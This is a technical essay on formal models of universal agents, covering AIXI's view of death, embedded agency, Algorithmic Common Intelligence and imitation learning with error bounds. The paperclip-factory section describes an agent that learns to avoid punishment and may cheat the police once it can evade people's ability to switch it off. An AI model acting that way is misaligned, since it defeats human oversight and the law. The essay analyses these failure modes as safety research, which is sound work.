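For an agent that maximises value, this kind of death is provably equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. A dead agent adds nothing more to its total reward, which is the same as adding zeros. So AIXI treats death as worth 0 even though nobody chose that number.

This is why, in the earlier example of a careful and a perilous action, subtracting 2 from every reward made the perilous one better. Subtracting a constant usually doesn't change which plan is best, because it lowers every plan's total equally, but here it lowers the total only for the steps when the agent is alive. Martin and colleagues prove that, with non-negative rewards, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain immediate death, provided that some other action has positive value. They also prove that, with negative rewards, the agent takes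 such an action whenever one is available. The designer can remove the effect by making death an explicit state in the environment and shifting its reward along with the others.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it could, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to die would be hard.

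AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it grows more confident that it is safe each time it survives. Suppose each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death, and AIXI starts by giving equal weight to this environment and to a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the risky environment by 0.9. After 44 steps the ratio is about 1 to 100, so AIXI is 99 per cent sure that it is in the safe environment, although the next step is as dangerous as the first. Only its own death would be evidence for the risky environment, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk falls to zero along the course it actually takes, whatever the true risk.

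An agent's estimate of the chance that an action would kill it needn't fall if the agent never takes that action. For example, an agent that always stays away from a cliff never gets evidence that jumping is safe, so it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

Treating missing probability as death lets AIXI consider that an anvil could end its experience, but doesn't account for damage that changes how the agent thinks.

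### When the environment runs the agent's code

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between the agent and its environment in two stages. In the first, the environment stores the agent's code and memory, while an outside computer of unlimited speed runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment returns the code it will actually use. The agent can now predict that people will upgrade it or that an accident will damage it. The paper notes that AIXI can't make such predictions even in principle.

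Their companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), considers environments that can alter only the agent's memory, and shows that in some of them the best behaviour has to be random. To illustrate, suppose a driver should go straight on at the first junction and turn at the second, but forgets the first before reaching the second. If the junctions look the same, any fixed rule makes him do the same thing at both, so he always fails, whereas if he tosses a coin at each junction he succeeds one time in four.

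In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. The agent is then a string of bits π₁ at the start, and whatever the environment turns it into afterwards. Its value is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is the utility and γₜ is the discount. AIXI's equation has a maximum at every step, but this one has none. The only maximum is over the first program π₁, which must not exceed a set length. After that, the physics of the environment determines everything, including how much computation the agent gets. Orseau and Ring remark that the only real choice belongs to whoever writes the first program, and that those programmers are part of the environment too.

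They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can fly in from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time. It may have to observe its surroundings and move, and after a few steps it may be unclear which cells belong to the agent.

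This framework comes closest to the situation of a real machine, but it yields very few results about how to act well. Orseau and Ring prove one limit for the case where the environment contains the agent's code. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, but gives every other agent 1. So no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the framework is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

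Agents can also go wrong when they reason about themselves. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent can put off an important task forever, because at each step it reasons that a later version will do it.

### Putting the agent's actions into the mixture

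The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let the programs in the mixture predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter define the resulting agent, Joint AIXI, and test the assumption.

AIXI treats its actions as interventions that give no evidence about which hypothesis is true, whereas Joint AIXI treats them as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the first gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of turning left while the second gives it 10 per cent. If the agent turns left, AIXI leaves the weights equal, but Joint AIXI raises the first hypothesis's weight to 90 per cent before predicting what happens next.

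Wyeth and Hutter test how well Joint AIXI learns in an environment that returns each action as the next percept. They prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, Joint AIXI's predictor never learns this rule. It gives the correct percept a probability well below 1 infinitely many times, so the probability it assigns to the whole run of percepts shrinks to zero. AIXI's predictor always gives the run at least a fixed positive probability, because "the percept copies the action" is one of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI has no hypothesis for that rule alone, because each of its hypotheses must also predict the actions.

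The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its mixture and so the usual guarantees don't cover them. But Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that defeats it. It is not yet known whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the mixture's predictions are rescaled so that no probability is missing, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance.

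Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own actions, avoids the problem by weighting policies and environments independently. Its choice of action therefore gives it no evidence about its environment, and it predicts percepts essentially as AIXI does. However, it can't represent a world in which a single cause explains both its actions and its environment.

Wyeth and Hutter favour a version of AIXI that researchers at MIRI built with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some self-referential questions at random. With this oracle, an agent's set of hypotheses can include the agent itself, so its own actions are among the things it can predict. One such oracle is limit computable, so a program can approach the agent's behaviour. However, the agent still has unlimited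 time to compute, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans and others, extends this approach to worlds that contain other learning agents. It argues that Joint AIXI also falls short because its history of interaction with an environment from its own class may not follow any distribution in its mixture. Solomonoff's guarantee requires the mixture to give the true hypothesis some weight, and meeting this requirement when agents have to predict themselves or one another is known as the grain-of-truth problem. Meulemans and colleagues solve it by combining reflective oracles with a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, and use the resulting mixture to define a universal agent that is part of the world it predicts. The solution shows that such an agent can be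 consistently defined, but not that anyone could run one. It also leaves the choice of goal open, and an embedded agent that maximises the reward in its percepts has the same reason as AIXI to use a delusion box.

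## Algorithmic Common Intelligence, which follows examples of right action

Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI) removes the reward from AIXI and instead gives the agent examples of right action to continue. The agent therefore has no reward signal to seize. Akira Pyinya proposed ACI in a series of LessWrong posts between about 2022 and 2024, and it has not been peer reviewed. Pyinya has written that the name is temporary, the model is still changing and the older posts may contain many errors. The posts are also inconsistent on points that affect whether the model works.

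The name refers to common law, where courts follow precedent. *A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI . 1* uses "precedent" to mean past events and behaviour in which the agent did the right thing, and treats these as the only available evidence about human values. The ninth post builds on this to define intelligence as doing the same thing in new situations as in examples of the right thing.

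It is difficult to define what counts as doing "the same" thing. Suppose a person turned the tap left in every recorded shower, but the agent's tap gives hot water on the right. Doing the same thing could mean turning the tap left or getting warm water. Pyinya uses Solomonoff induction to settle this, so "the same" is whatever action the short programs that fit the examples would output next. This depends on the choice of reference machine, as it does for AIXI.

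### Drawing a policy at random

*Beyond Rewards and Values*, the first post, starts from the two boundaries in AIXI's definition, one around the agent and one around the reward. Solomonoff induction needs neither, because it can predict any computable sequence. ACI removes the reward boundary but keeps the agent boundary, so an ACI agent is as immortal and unchangeable as AIXI. Pyinya leaves a version without the agent boundary for later work.

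The agent consists of a memory, which stores every percept and action so far, and a policy evaluator. At each step the evaluator uses Solomonoff induction to give every candidate policy a weight. Short policies start with more weight, and a policy loses weight if it assigned the recorded actions a low probability. The agent then draws one policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and takes the action that policy gives. ACI thus uses a mixture to predict what someone acting rightly would do and takes the predicted action, whereas AIXI uses its mixture to predict the world and then picks the best action.

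Suppose the examples are a hundred winter showers, and two policies fit all of them. One takes 10 bits and always makes the water warm. The other takes 12 bits and makes it warm in winter but cool in summer. Their weights are 4 to 1, so on the first hot day the agent turns the tap towards warm with probability 0.8 and towards cool with probability 0.2. Under Pyinya's definition, the agent draws a policy again at every step. If the weights stay the same, ten draws in a row will agree only about 11 per cent of the time, and in the other cases the agent will change the tap's direction at least once.

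Thompson sampling, which draws an environment instead of a policy, avoids this by keeping each draw for a long time. ACI could avoid it by counting its latest action as another example, but it would then treat its own random draw as evidence of what is right. *Universal AI as Imitation* addresses this error by separating interventions from evidence.

A policy can be a constant action, a reflex, the maximisation of some value or a combination of these. For example, an animal seeks food until a reflex switches off its appetite. Pyinya therefore regards an agent that maximises a single quantity as a special case. In this view, the policy of most agents resembles an ecosystem of smaller policies that balance one another.

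### Examples from ancestors and examples from people

In natural ACI, the examples come from the agent's evolutionary history. Its ancestors all survived to reproduce, so Pyinya counts everything they did as right, at least in the environments where they lived. A living organism's own actions also count as right for as long as it stays alive. Domesticated species are an exception, because people decide what is right for them. Real organisms only approximate natural ACI, because they can't store such a long record in full and instead keep a compressed version that loses detail.

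A reader objected that survival is not a lasting guide, since extinctions have precedents too. Pyinya replied that extinct species left no descendants to carry their genes. This explains why the record contains only survivors, but it does not show that survival makes an action right.

In artificial ACI, people provide the examples. The agent begins with a supervised stage, in which every recorded action is right by definition, and then acts by itself in an unsupervised stage. It can still use new percepts to improve its model of the world, but its own actions are not guaranteed to be right, so only part of its record of actions counts as evidence about policies. Further supervised stages can follow.

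### The paperclip factory

Pyinya illustrates artificial ACI with a machine that makes paperclips. The example refers to a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligence that maximises the number of paperclips, regardless of the harm to people.

In the supervised stage, a person operates a robot while a recorder stores its percepts and actions. The recordings have to show the robot obtaining resources, not just working in a factory where power and materials are always available. It can get them by trading with people or by taking them legally from nature, for example by collecting solar power and smelting iron from sand. From these recordings the agent learns to make paperclips, preserve itself, acquire resources and obey the law. It also learns which goal takes priority when they conflict. If the operator never broke the law to make more paperclips, the agent learns that obeying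 the law comes first.

The agent then works alone, with more computing power than its operators had. It may have learned to avoid punishment instead of to obey the law, which makes little difference until it can cheat the police. It may also change the world so much, perhaps with nanomachines, that neither the examples nor people's own judgment can determine what is right. In the next supervised stage, people judge the agent's actions and save only the right ones as examples. Pyinya wants these stages to be close enough together that people can switch the agent off safely.

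More recordings don't necessarily correct the mistake about punishment. If "avoid punishment" takes 20 bits to describe and "obey the law" takes 25, the first policy remains 32 times as probable as long as both fit every recording. To rule out the first policy, people have to record someone obeying the law when nobody could catch them breaking it. Examples have an advantage over reward here, because an operator can at least demonstrate honesty when unsupervised, while no honest reward could show the kitchen robot that the number on its wire doesn't matter. However, operators can only demonstrate this for temptations that somebody thinks of in advance.

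*ACI#5* relies less on human correction. It argues that people can't encode values into a superhuman AI, which would keep developing its own values from precedents, and that natural or artificial selection would eliminate agents that did wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the first post's concern about switching the agent off, because people can't select against an agent they can no longer stop.

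Pyinya also expects the agent to make paperclips much more efficiently than the operator did, but the definition gives little support for this. The recordings reflect the operator's speed and mistakes, and the policies that best predict the recordings will reproduce both. To do better, the agent would need to learn what the operator was trying to achieve. A later post acknowledges the concern that such an agent might never outperform its examples, but defers the answer.

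### Is value learning a special case?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. It produces a reward function that the behaviour seems to maximise. An agent such as AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limited program length and computing time, could then maximise that function. Pyinya claims that this combination is a special case of artificial ACI.

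The proof restricts ACI's candidate policies to those that maximise some value function. Inverse reinforcement learning also estimates a person's policy under this restriction, and AIXItl can carry out the estimated policy. Pyinya concludes that combining the two is equivalent to the restricted ACI agent.

The claim that ACI is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning combined with AIXItl is wrong as stated. AIXItl with a fixed reward function is computable, so it is one of ACI's candidate policies, but the two agents are equivalent only if they learn the same behaviour from the same examples. Suppose a chess player overlooks a threat and loses his queen. Inverse reinforcement learning can allow for mistakes and infer that he wanted to win, and AIXItl, given enough computing time, would then keep its queen. ACI weights policies by how well they predict the recorded moves. "Always play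 the best move" gives the blunder zero probability, so it loses all its weight. ACI will favour something like "play to win, but miss one threat in fifty", and will play that way itself. It also draws from many policies, while the combination commits to one reward function.

Inverse reinforcement learning can't determine from behaviour alone which parts of a person's behaviour express their goal and which are mistakes, a problem Pyinya cites from work by Stuart Armstrong. ACI doesn't need to separate the two because it copies both.

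### Deriving goals, utility and reward from precedent

The third numbered post is an attempt to derive goals from precedents. Pyinya rewrote this part of the theory after finding many errors in it. The discarded version compared the policies inferred from a possible future with those inferred from the precedent, and gave the future higher utility the more closely the policies matched.

In the new version, a possible world w is a history extended to some future step. A judgment function J gives a history or a world the value 1 if the agent did the right thing and 0 if it didn't. A precedent is a history in which J is 1 at every step, so any beginning of a precedent is also a precedent. Pyinya then defines the familiar terms as follows:

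- The expected utility of a world is the probability that it is right: U(w) = P(J(w) = 1 | w).
- The goal for a future step is the world with the highest expected utility at that step. The agent has a separate goal for every future step.
- The value of a policy is the average utility of the worlds it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
- The reward between two histories is the difference between their values.

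If a plan has a 0.6 chance of turning out right, and a successful first step raises this to 0.9, the step earns a reward of 0.3. Bowling and colleagues turned utility into reward in a similar way. Pyinya notes that the utility satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Any ranking by expected utility does, so this doesn't set ACI apart. Because the utility satisfies the axioms, this version of ACI can't represent goals that violate them, such as Bob's limit on his risk of a fine.

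*ACI#8* adds that value depends on the whole history as well as the present state. For example, a third apple within an hour may give less satisfaction than the first. The post uses this to explain why agents discount future rewards. It argues that many histories can lead to the same distant state, so the state's value is uncertain, and that the discount factor measures this uncertainty. But uncertainty pulls an estimate towards the average, not towards zero as a discount does. Pyinya accepts that things of little value today may become more valuable, and says the distant value of helium is highly uncertain because it depends on fusion power. The argument might explain why people discount unusually good prospects, but it doesn't produce a general discount or a rate.

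### Where the proof fails

To use these definitions, the agent has to calculate from precedents how likely a new world is to be right. Pyinya offers a theorem that the agent's goal is the most probable continuation of the precedent. If the theorem were true, Solomonoff induction could find goals by prediction alone.

Pyinya recognises that an agent may have several right choices, whereas a sequence has only one continuation. The proof therefore inserts a judgment after each percept and action, so that a precedent reads

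e₁ a₁ 1 e₂ a₂ 1 e₃ a₃ 1 …

The utility of a world is then the probability that its last judgment is 1. It equals the probability of the world with a final judgment of 1 divided by the probability of the world with that judgment left open.

A program needs only a short, fixed addition to print all these 1s. Pyinya concludes that the judgments subtract a constant from the probability of the world, C₁ in the numerator and a smaller C₂ in the denominator:

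U(w) = (P(w) − C₁) / (P(w) − C₂).

As long as P(w) is larger than C₂, this ratio increases with P(w), so the most probable world gets the highest utility. But in Solomonoff's scheme a longer program multiplies the weight by a factor. An extra c bits multiply it by 2^(−c). With factors F₁ and F₂ in place of the constants, the ratio becomes

F₁ · P(w) / (F₂ · P(w)) = F₁ / F₂,

which is the same for every world. The following numbers show the difference.

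| World | P(w) | Subtracting 0.05 and 0.02 | Multiplying by 1/4 and 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.38 = 0.92 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.63 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.04 / −0.01 = 4 | 0.5 |

Subtraction gives world C a "probability" of 4. Long histories usually have very small probabilities, so this would happen often. Multiplication avoids this problem, but the proof then gives no reason to prefer one world to another. The factors are approximate and may vary between worlds, but nothing in the argument makes them favour the more probable ones.

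A counterexample shows that the theorem itself can be false. Suppose half of all possible histories are right. In half of the right histories and half of the wrong ones, a driver goes straight home. In a tenth of the right histories and none of the wrong ones, the driver pulls over to let an ambulance pass. If going home is the most common continuation of a precedent, then according to the theorem, it is the goal. But going home is right only half the time, less often than pulling over, which is always right.

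The theorem would hold if wrong histories were spread evenly over all possible behaviour. The most common right behaviour would then also be the most likely to be right. Precedents can't show whether the spread is even, because they contain no wrong histories.

### Learning only from right actions

The lack of wrong histories also makes the judgments uninformative. Every judgment in a precedent is 1, which is what the hypothesis "everything is right" predicts. Suppose this hypothesis takes 5 bits to describe and "only legal actions are right" takes 25. Both predict every recorded judgment perfectly, so the odds stay at 2²⁰ to 1 in favor of the first, or about a million to one, however many precedents the agent sees. If these were the only hypotheses, the agent would be almost certain that a theft was right.

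Pyinya discusses the possibility that everything really is right. An agent in such a carefree world would probably follow a simple policy, so a complicated precedent suggests that the world isn't carefree. This is a good answer, but its evidence comes from the actions, not the judgments. To use that evidence, each hypothesis must predict what the agent did. Suppose "everything is right" gives equal probability to a legal and an illegal action whenever the agent could choose either, and the other hypothesis always predicts the legal one.

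| Legal choices recorded | Odds if hypotheses predict only judgments | Odds if they also predict choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | About 1,000,000 to 1 for "everything is right" | About 1,000,000 to 1 for "everything is right" |
| 20 | Unchanged | Even |
| 30 | Unchanged | 1,024 to 1 for "only legal actions are right" |

Learning from positive examples is well known to be difficult in the study of language. In 1967 E. Mark Gold considered a learner that sees one correct sentence after another and must eventually settle on the right language for good. He proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

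The proof uses an opponent who chooses the examples. The opponent repeats sentences from a finite part of the infinite language until the learner guesses that part, then adds a new sentence and waits for the learner to guess the larger part. The learner either keeps making these guesses and never settles on the infinite language, or stops making them and fails on one of the finite languages. The same class becomes learnable if the learner also receives labelled examples of incorrect sentences.

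Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi showed in 2007 that a Solomonoff-style learner can succeed with positive examples alone. They assume the examples come from a computable random process instead of an opponent, and they require good predictions instead of a final, exact answer. Their result follows from the bound on the universal mixture's total loss.

Suppose that at some step the learner gives a total probability of D to things the source of the examples never does, leaving 1 − D for the things it does. On average, the learner's loss at this step then exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the source by at least −log₂(1 − D) bits, which is at least 1.44 · D. The expected excess over all steps is at most K(μ) bits, where μ is the source, so the expected sum of the Ds is at most about 0.69 · K(μ). For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this sum is less than 700 over an infinite run, so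 D must shrink towards zero.

ACI can therefore learn from precedents that contain no wrong examples, provided that its hypotheses predict behaviour. The guarantee applies while the original source continues to produce the histories, but it doesn't automatically extend to histories in which the ACI agent has taken over.

### The later formula

The ninth post leaves out the judgments. Let A be a sequence of examples of the right thing, B a possible future and R the event of doing the right thing. Then

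P(R | AB) = M(AB | A),

where M is Solomonoff's prior and the right side equals M(AB) / M(A), the probability that B follows A. Take the string 010101 as the example of right action, with the three hypotheses from the earlier illustration of Solomonoff induction. The continuation 01 gets (128 + 2)/137, or about 0.95, while 11 gets (2 + 1)/137, or about 0.02.

This formula keeps the hypothesis that everything is right from being favored by default, because each hypothesis has to predict the examples themselves. But it equates the probability that a future is right with the probability that it comes next, even though many futures could each be right with probability 1 and their probabilities of coming next can't add up to more than 1. If a day contains 20 choices between two equally acceptable options, such as tea or coffee, the formula gives each version of the day a score of at most 2^(−20),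 about one in a million, even if all of them are right. The third post had already described this problem of several right choices.

The formula can still rank futures of the same length, but it ranks them by how typical their actions and percepts are together. Suppose the examples contain two actions equally often. One always leads to the same percept, while the other leads to either of two percepts with equal probability. The future with the predictable action scores 1/2, and each future with the other action scores 1/4. An agent that maximised this score would always choose the predictable action, although the examples favour neither.

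Pyinya nevertheless argues that no superintelligence would maximise the score at any cost, because B includes the costs. A future in which the agent fills the world with paperclips is an unlikely continuation of recordings of an operator lawfully making a moderate number. This is an advantage over rewarding the agent for each paperclip, but it depends on the examples showing restraint and on the percepts revealing the costs of the agent's actions.

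### The dark room

An objection to active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also concerns a preference for predictable futures. According to the theory, the brain reduces the mismatch between its model and the world by changing either the model or the world. Critics ask why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens, until it starves.

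Pyinya answers that the creature has to predict the right thing to do. In its own experience and that of its ancestors, animals in similar situations nearly always left. Animals that stayed and starved passed on no memories of doing so. From these examples, the creature predicts that it will leave, and starving in the room would be the surprising outcome.

This answer resembles the standard reply that organisms act to keep their bodies within the limits that allow them to live. Pyinya adds an explanation of where that tendency comes from. The answer works if the agent predicts only its action from the examples. It is less secure under the later formula, which also rewards predictable percepts, because the examples may not favour leaving strongly enough to outweigh the uncertainty outside.

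The same records would also mislead the agent about danger. Nobody's experience includes their own core temperature falling below 20°C, so a predictor that used only survivors' experiences could predict that this never happens. Pyinya therefore wants the agent to make two predictions, one from examples of right action and one from the laws of physics. The agent can infer from watching others die that its own body obeys the same laws. The division is sensible, but M(AB | A) is a single probability and doesn't separate the two predictions.

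### Who provides the examples

In a comment on *Beyond Rewards and Values*, a reader who favours active inference divides intelligence into learning how the world works, learning what to prefer and acting on both. The reader argues that ACI mainly does the first, always relies on the past and can't foresee what would be right in a new kind of situation. To the reader, the repeated supervised stages look like a patch and are unlikely to scale. They also require a caretaker to decide what, when and how to teach the agent. If the caretaker is another AI, something must have taught that AI, and so on without end. The reader concludes that ACI can't be a universal model of intelligence.

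Pyinya replies that the caretaker is natural or artificial selection, which works like a filter. Both models rely on something outside the agent to establish what is right. In AIXI it is whoever assigns the rewards, and in ACI it is the environment that determined which ancestors survived. Since natural selection also shaped animals' reward circuits, Pyinya considers ACI at least as eligible as AIXI to be a universal model.

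The comparison with AIXI is fair, and natural selection ends the regress for organisms, because nobody had to teach it. For a machine, though, artificial selection means people choose which actions to keep, so those people are the caretaker the reader asked about. The reply also doesn't answer the point about foresight. A filter works only after something has happened, and in the nanomachine example Pyinya accepts that people would need time to develop new preferences before an agent could learn them.

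Pyinya suggests that anyone who simply wants ACI to achieve a goal can employ people or goal-directed agents to pursue it and use their behaviour as examples. This works only if somebody can already do the task. A person who could recognise a cure for a disease could reward AIXI for finding one, but couldn't directly ask ACI for one without examples of someone finding a cure.

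## Universal imitation with proven error bounds

An agent that continues examples of right action adds its own actions to the history, and its designer has to decide whether these count as further examples. If they do, the agent makes the same inference as Joint AIXI. Suppose two hypotheses about how to use a tap agree on how the water responds, but the first gives a left turn probability 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. If the agent weights them equally and happens to turn left, the weights become 90:10, although the agent has learned nothing about taps.

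The error then reinforces itself. The agent now turns left with probability 0.82, and a second left turn raises the weight to almost 99 per cent. Because it treats its own random actions as evidence, the agent becomes practically certain of one hypothesis or the other in the long run, each with probability one half.

### Actions as interventions

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model built from records of the expert predicts, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it treats this pick like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that its box contains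 the prize, although the true chance is one half.

The expert's choice was informative because the position of the prize caused it. The model's choice has no such cause, so the model should treat it as an intervention. Write θ for the hidden position, a for the action and o for what the box turns out to contain. The two ways of updating give each position a weight proportional to

- P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a), if the action counts as evidence
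- P(θ) · P(o | θ, a), if it counts as an intervention.

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way, but the model still learns from what it finds in the box. Ortega and colleagues compare this with a mechanism in the brain that sends a copy of each motor command to the senses, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

Applying the remedy requires knowing what causes what, because two situations can have the same joint probabilities and still call for different updates. If someone hid the prize only after seeing which box the model had picked, the pick could be informative about the prize's position, because it would have helped determine it.

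A second example has five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that doesn't know which machine is best played six runs of twenty rounds. In the three runs where it counted its own choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine twice. In the three where it treated them as interventions, it was always playing mainly the best machine by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain the result. If the choice counts as evidence, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any machine not played, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A round without a payout multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together these double the odds, so each loss on a machine makes the imitator more confident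 that it is the best. If the choice is treated as an intervention, only the factor of 1/3 applies, and a loss lowers the odds.

The error matters less when the observations reveal the hidden fact. If the boxes had glass lids, the model would observe the prize before choosing, and both updates would give the same answer.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, had already derived a general rule from this distinction. They consider an engineer who has a suitable controller for each of several environments but doesn't know which environment the machine will face. The engineer wants one agent that behaves as much as possible like the right controller. They measure the difference between the agent and that controller by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode one source's output with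 a code designed for another.

If past actions count as interventions, exactly one agent minimises this difference. It keeps a weight for every pair of environment and controller, and changes the weights only when an observation arrives. At each step it samples a pair with probability proportional to its weight and takes an action that the pair's controller recommends. This Bayesian control rule is a form of Thompson sampling, derived here from a principle rather than proposed as a heuristic.

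The rule doesn't always converge on the right controller. Two environments may look the same while the agent follows one controller and differ only in places it would reach by following another, so it may need to follow the second controller for a long time before it can tell them apart. Ortega and Braun prove that the rule converges for a finite set of pairs if the accumulated evidence stays close to its average and environments that look the same under the right controller call for the same actions.

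The tap problem violates the second condition. Both hypotheses predict the same water, so an agent that doesn't count its own actions as evidence keeps the hypotheses at 50:50 forever and turns left half the time. It no longer deceives itself, but it never learns which way to turn. The control rule works when the environment determines the right behaviour, and somebody must already have worked out what that behaviour is, usually by optimising a reward. For example, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) mixes controllers that are each optimal for a particular task.

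An agent without a reward needs another source of evidence about what to do. Ortega and colleagues describe a training method in which an expert is present throughout. The agent assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, then takes an action sampled from these probabilities. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the agent's loss depends on the probability it gave that action. The next situation depends on the agent's action, so the expert also has to show what they would do after the agent's mistakes.

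Recordings can't replace the expert in this method, since the rest of a recording no longer applies once the agent departs from the recorded action. Switching to another recording that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, because the expert in that recording may have known something different. In the game with two boxes, a recording that starts with the expert choosing the left box comes from a day when the prize was on the left. More recordings wouldn't fix this. Ortega and colleagues called learning to act from recordings alone an open problem, and the ACI agent in the paperclip factory has to solve that problem whenever it works unsupervised.

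### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator can still consult the demonstrator but does so less and less often. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment resets. This paper's theorems apply to a single history that never resets, and the environment and the demonstrator's behaviour may depend on all of that history.

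The imitator has a countable set of models of the demonstrator, such as all programs that run within a certain time, each with a prior weight. It updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose, so it can't learn from its own. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
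2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
3. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

In the tap problem, the lowest probability is 0.1 for each direction, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability of 0.8. If the demonstrator turns left, that counts as evidence and raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90 per cent. With α = 0.01, the second hypothesis leaves the top set once the demonstrator has turned left three more times than right. The imitator then turns left with probability 0.9 and stops asking.

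The imitator might stop asking too early if a demonstrator who prefers the right happens to begin with three left turns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the true model ever leaving the top set is at most α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. Here the bound is 0.01/0.5, or 2 per cent. A smaller α makes this mistake rarer, but the imitator keeps asking for longer.

Their bound on queries concerns θ, the probability of asking at a given step. If there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

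s = A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, θ shrinks towards zero, although the total number of queries can be infinite. In a simulation, the imitator recommends restaurants to a travel agency's three clients, using about half a million models of the agent who normally does this. A client who notices that the recommendations don't follow their preferences leaves. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. The bound is extremely loose, since s is about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight. The theorem guarantees that asking becomes rare, but only the simulation gives any idea of how soon, and only for a small problem.

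The other main theorem concerns unlikely events. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator takes each action on its own with at most the demonstrator's probability, and asking adds at most θ times that probability. The total is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability, so actions the demonstrator would never take don't happen. These factors multiply over time, so the imitator must also ask less and less.

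Let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true model stays in the top set, is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3) / 3)]³.

This limit goes to zero as p does, but very slowly. For the tap problem over a thousand steps, it falls below 1, and so begins to rule anything out, only when p is below about 10^(−21,000). The limit is therefore useful in practice only for events that the demonstrator almost never causes. For those events, it holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier results assumed that the possible harm was bounded.

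Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the true demonstrator must be among the models, which is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The designer also has to choose α well below w without knowing w. The theorem about unlikely events also requires the environment to respond the same way whoever chose the action.

### Programs that write the whole transcript

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends Solomonoff's mixture to imitation and obtains a much smaller error bound. Its hypotheses are programs that generate an entire transcript, including the agent's part. A program in AIXI's mixture takes actions as input and outputs percepts, while a policy in ACI outputs only actions. Each of Ortega's programs outputs both actions and percepts, with no internal division between policy and environment. Shorter programs have more weight, as usual, and the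 resulting mixture is called M.

The transcript is a single stream of symbols, and a separate rule called the gate determines whether the agent or the world writes each one. Whatever the agent writes before the gate switches is one action, and whatever the world then writes is one observation. An action can be a word, a long report or a whole experiment. The world includes any people who take part.

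The agent updates its weights only on what the world writes. After t rounds, the weight of program p is proportional to

w(p) · p(o₁ | a₁) · p(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · … · p(oₜ | a₁o₁ … aₜ).

This product excludes the program's predictions about the agent's own actions. To act, the agent draws a program with probability proportional to its current weight and uses that program's predictions to generate the next action. It therefore uses the same weights to predict the world and to choose its actions, and its definition doesn't involve maximising anything.

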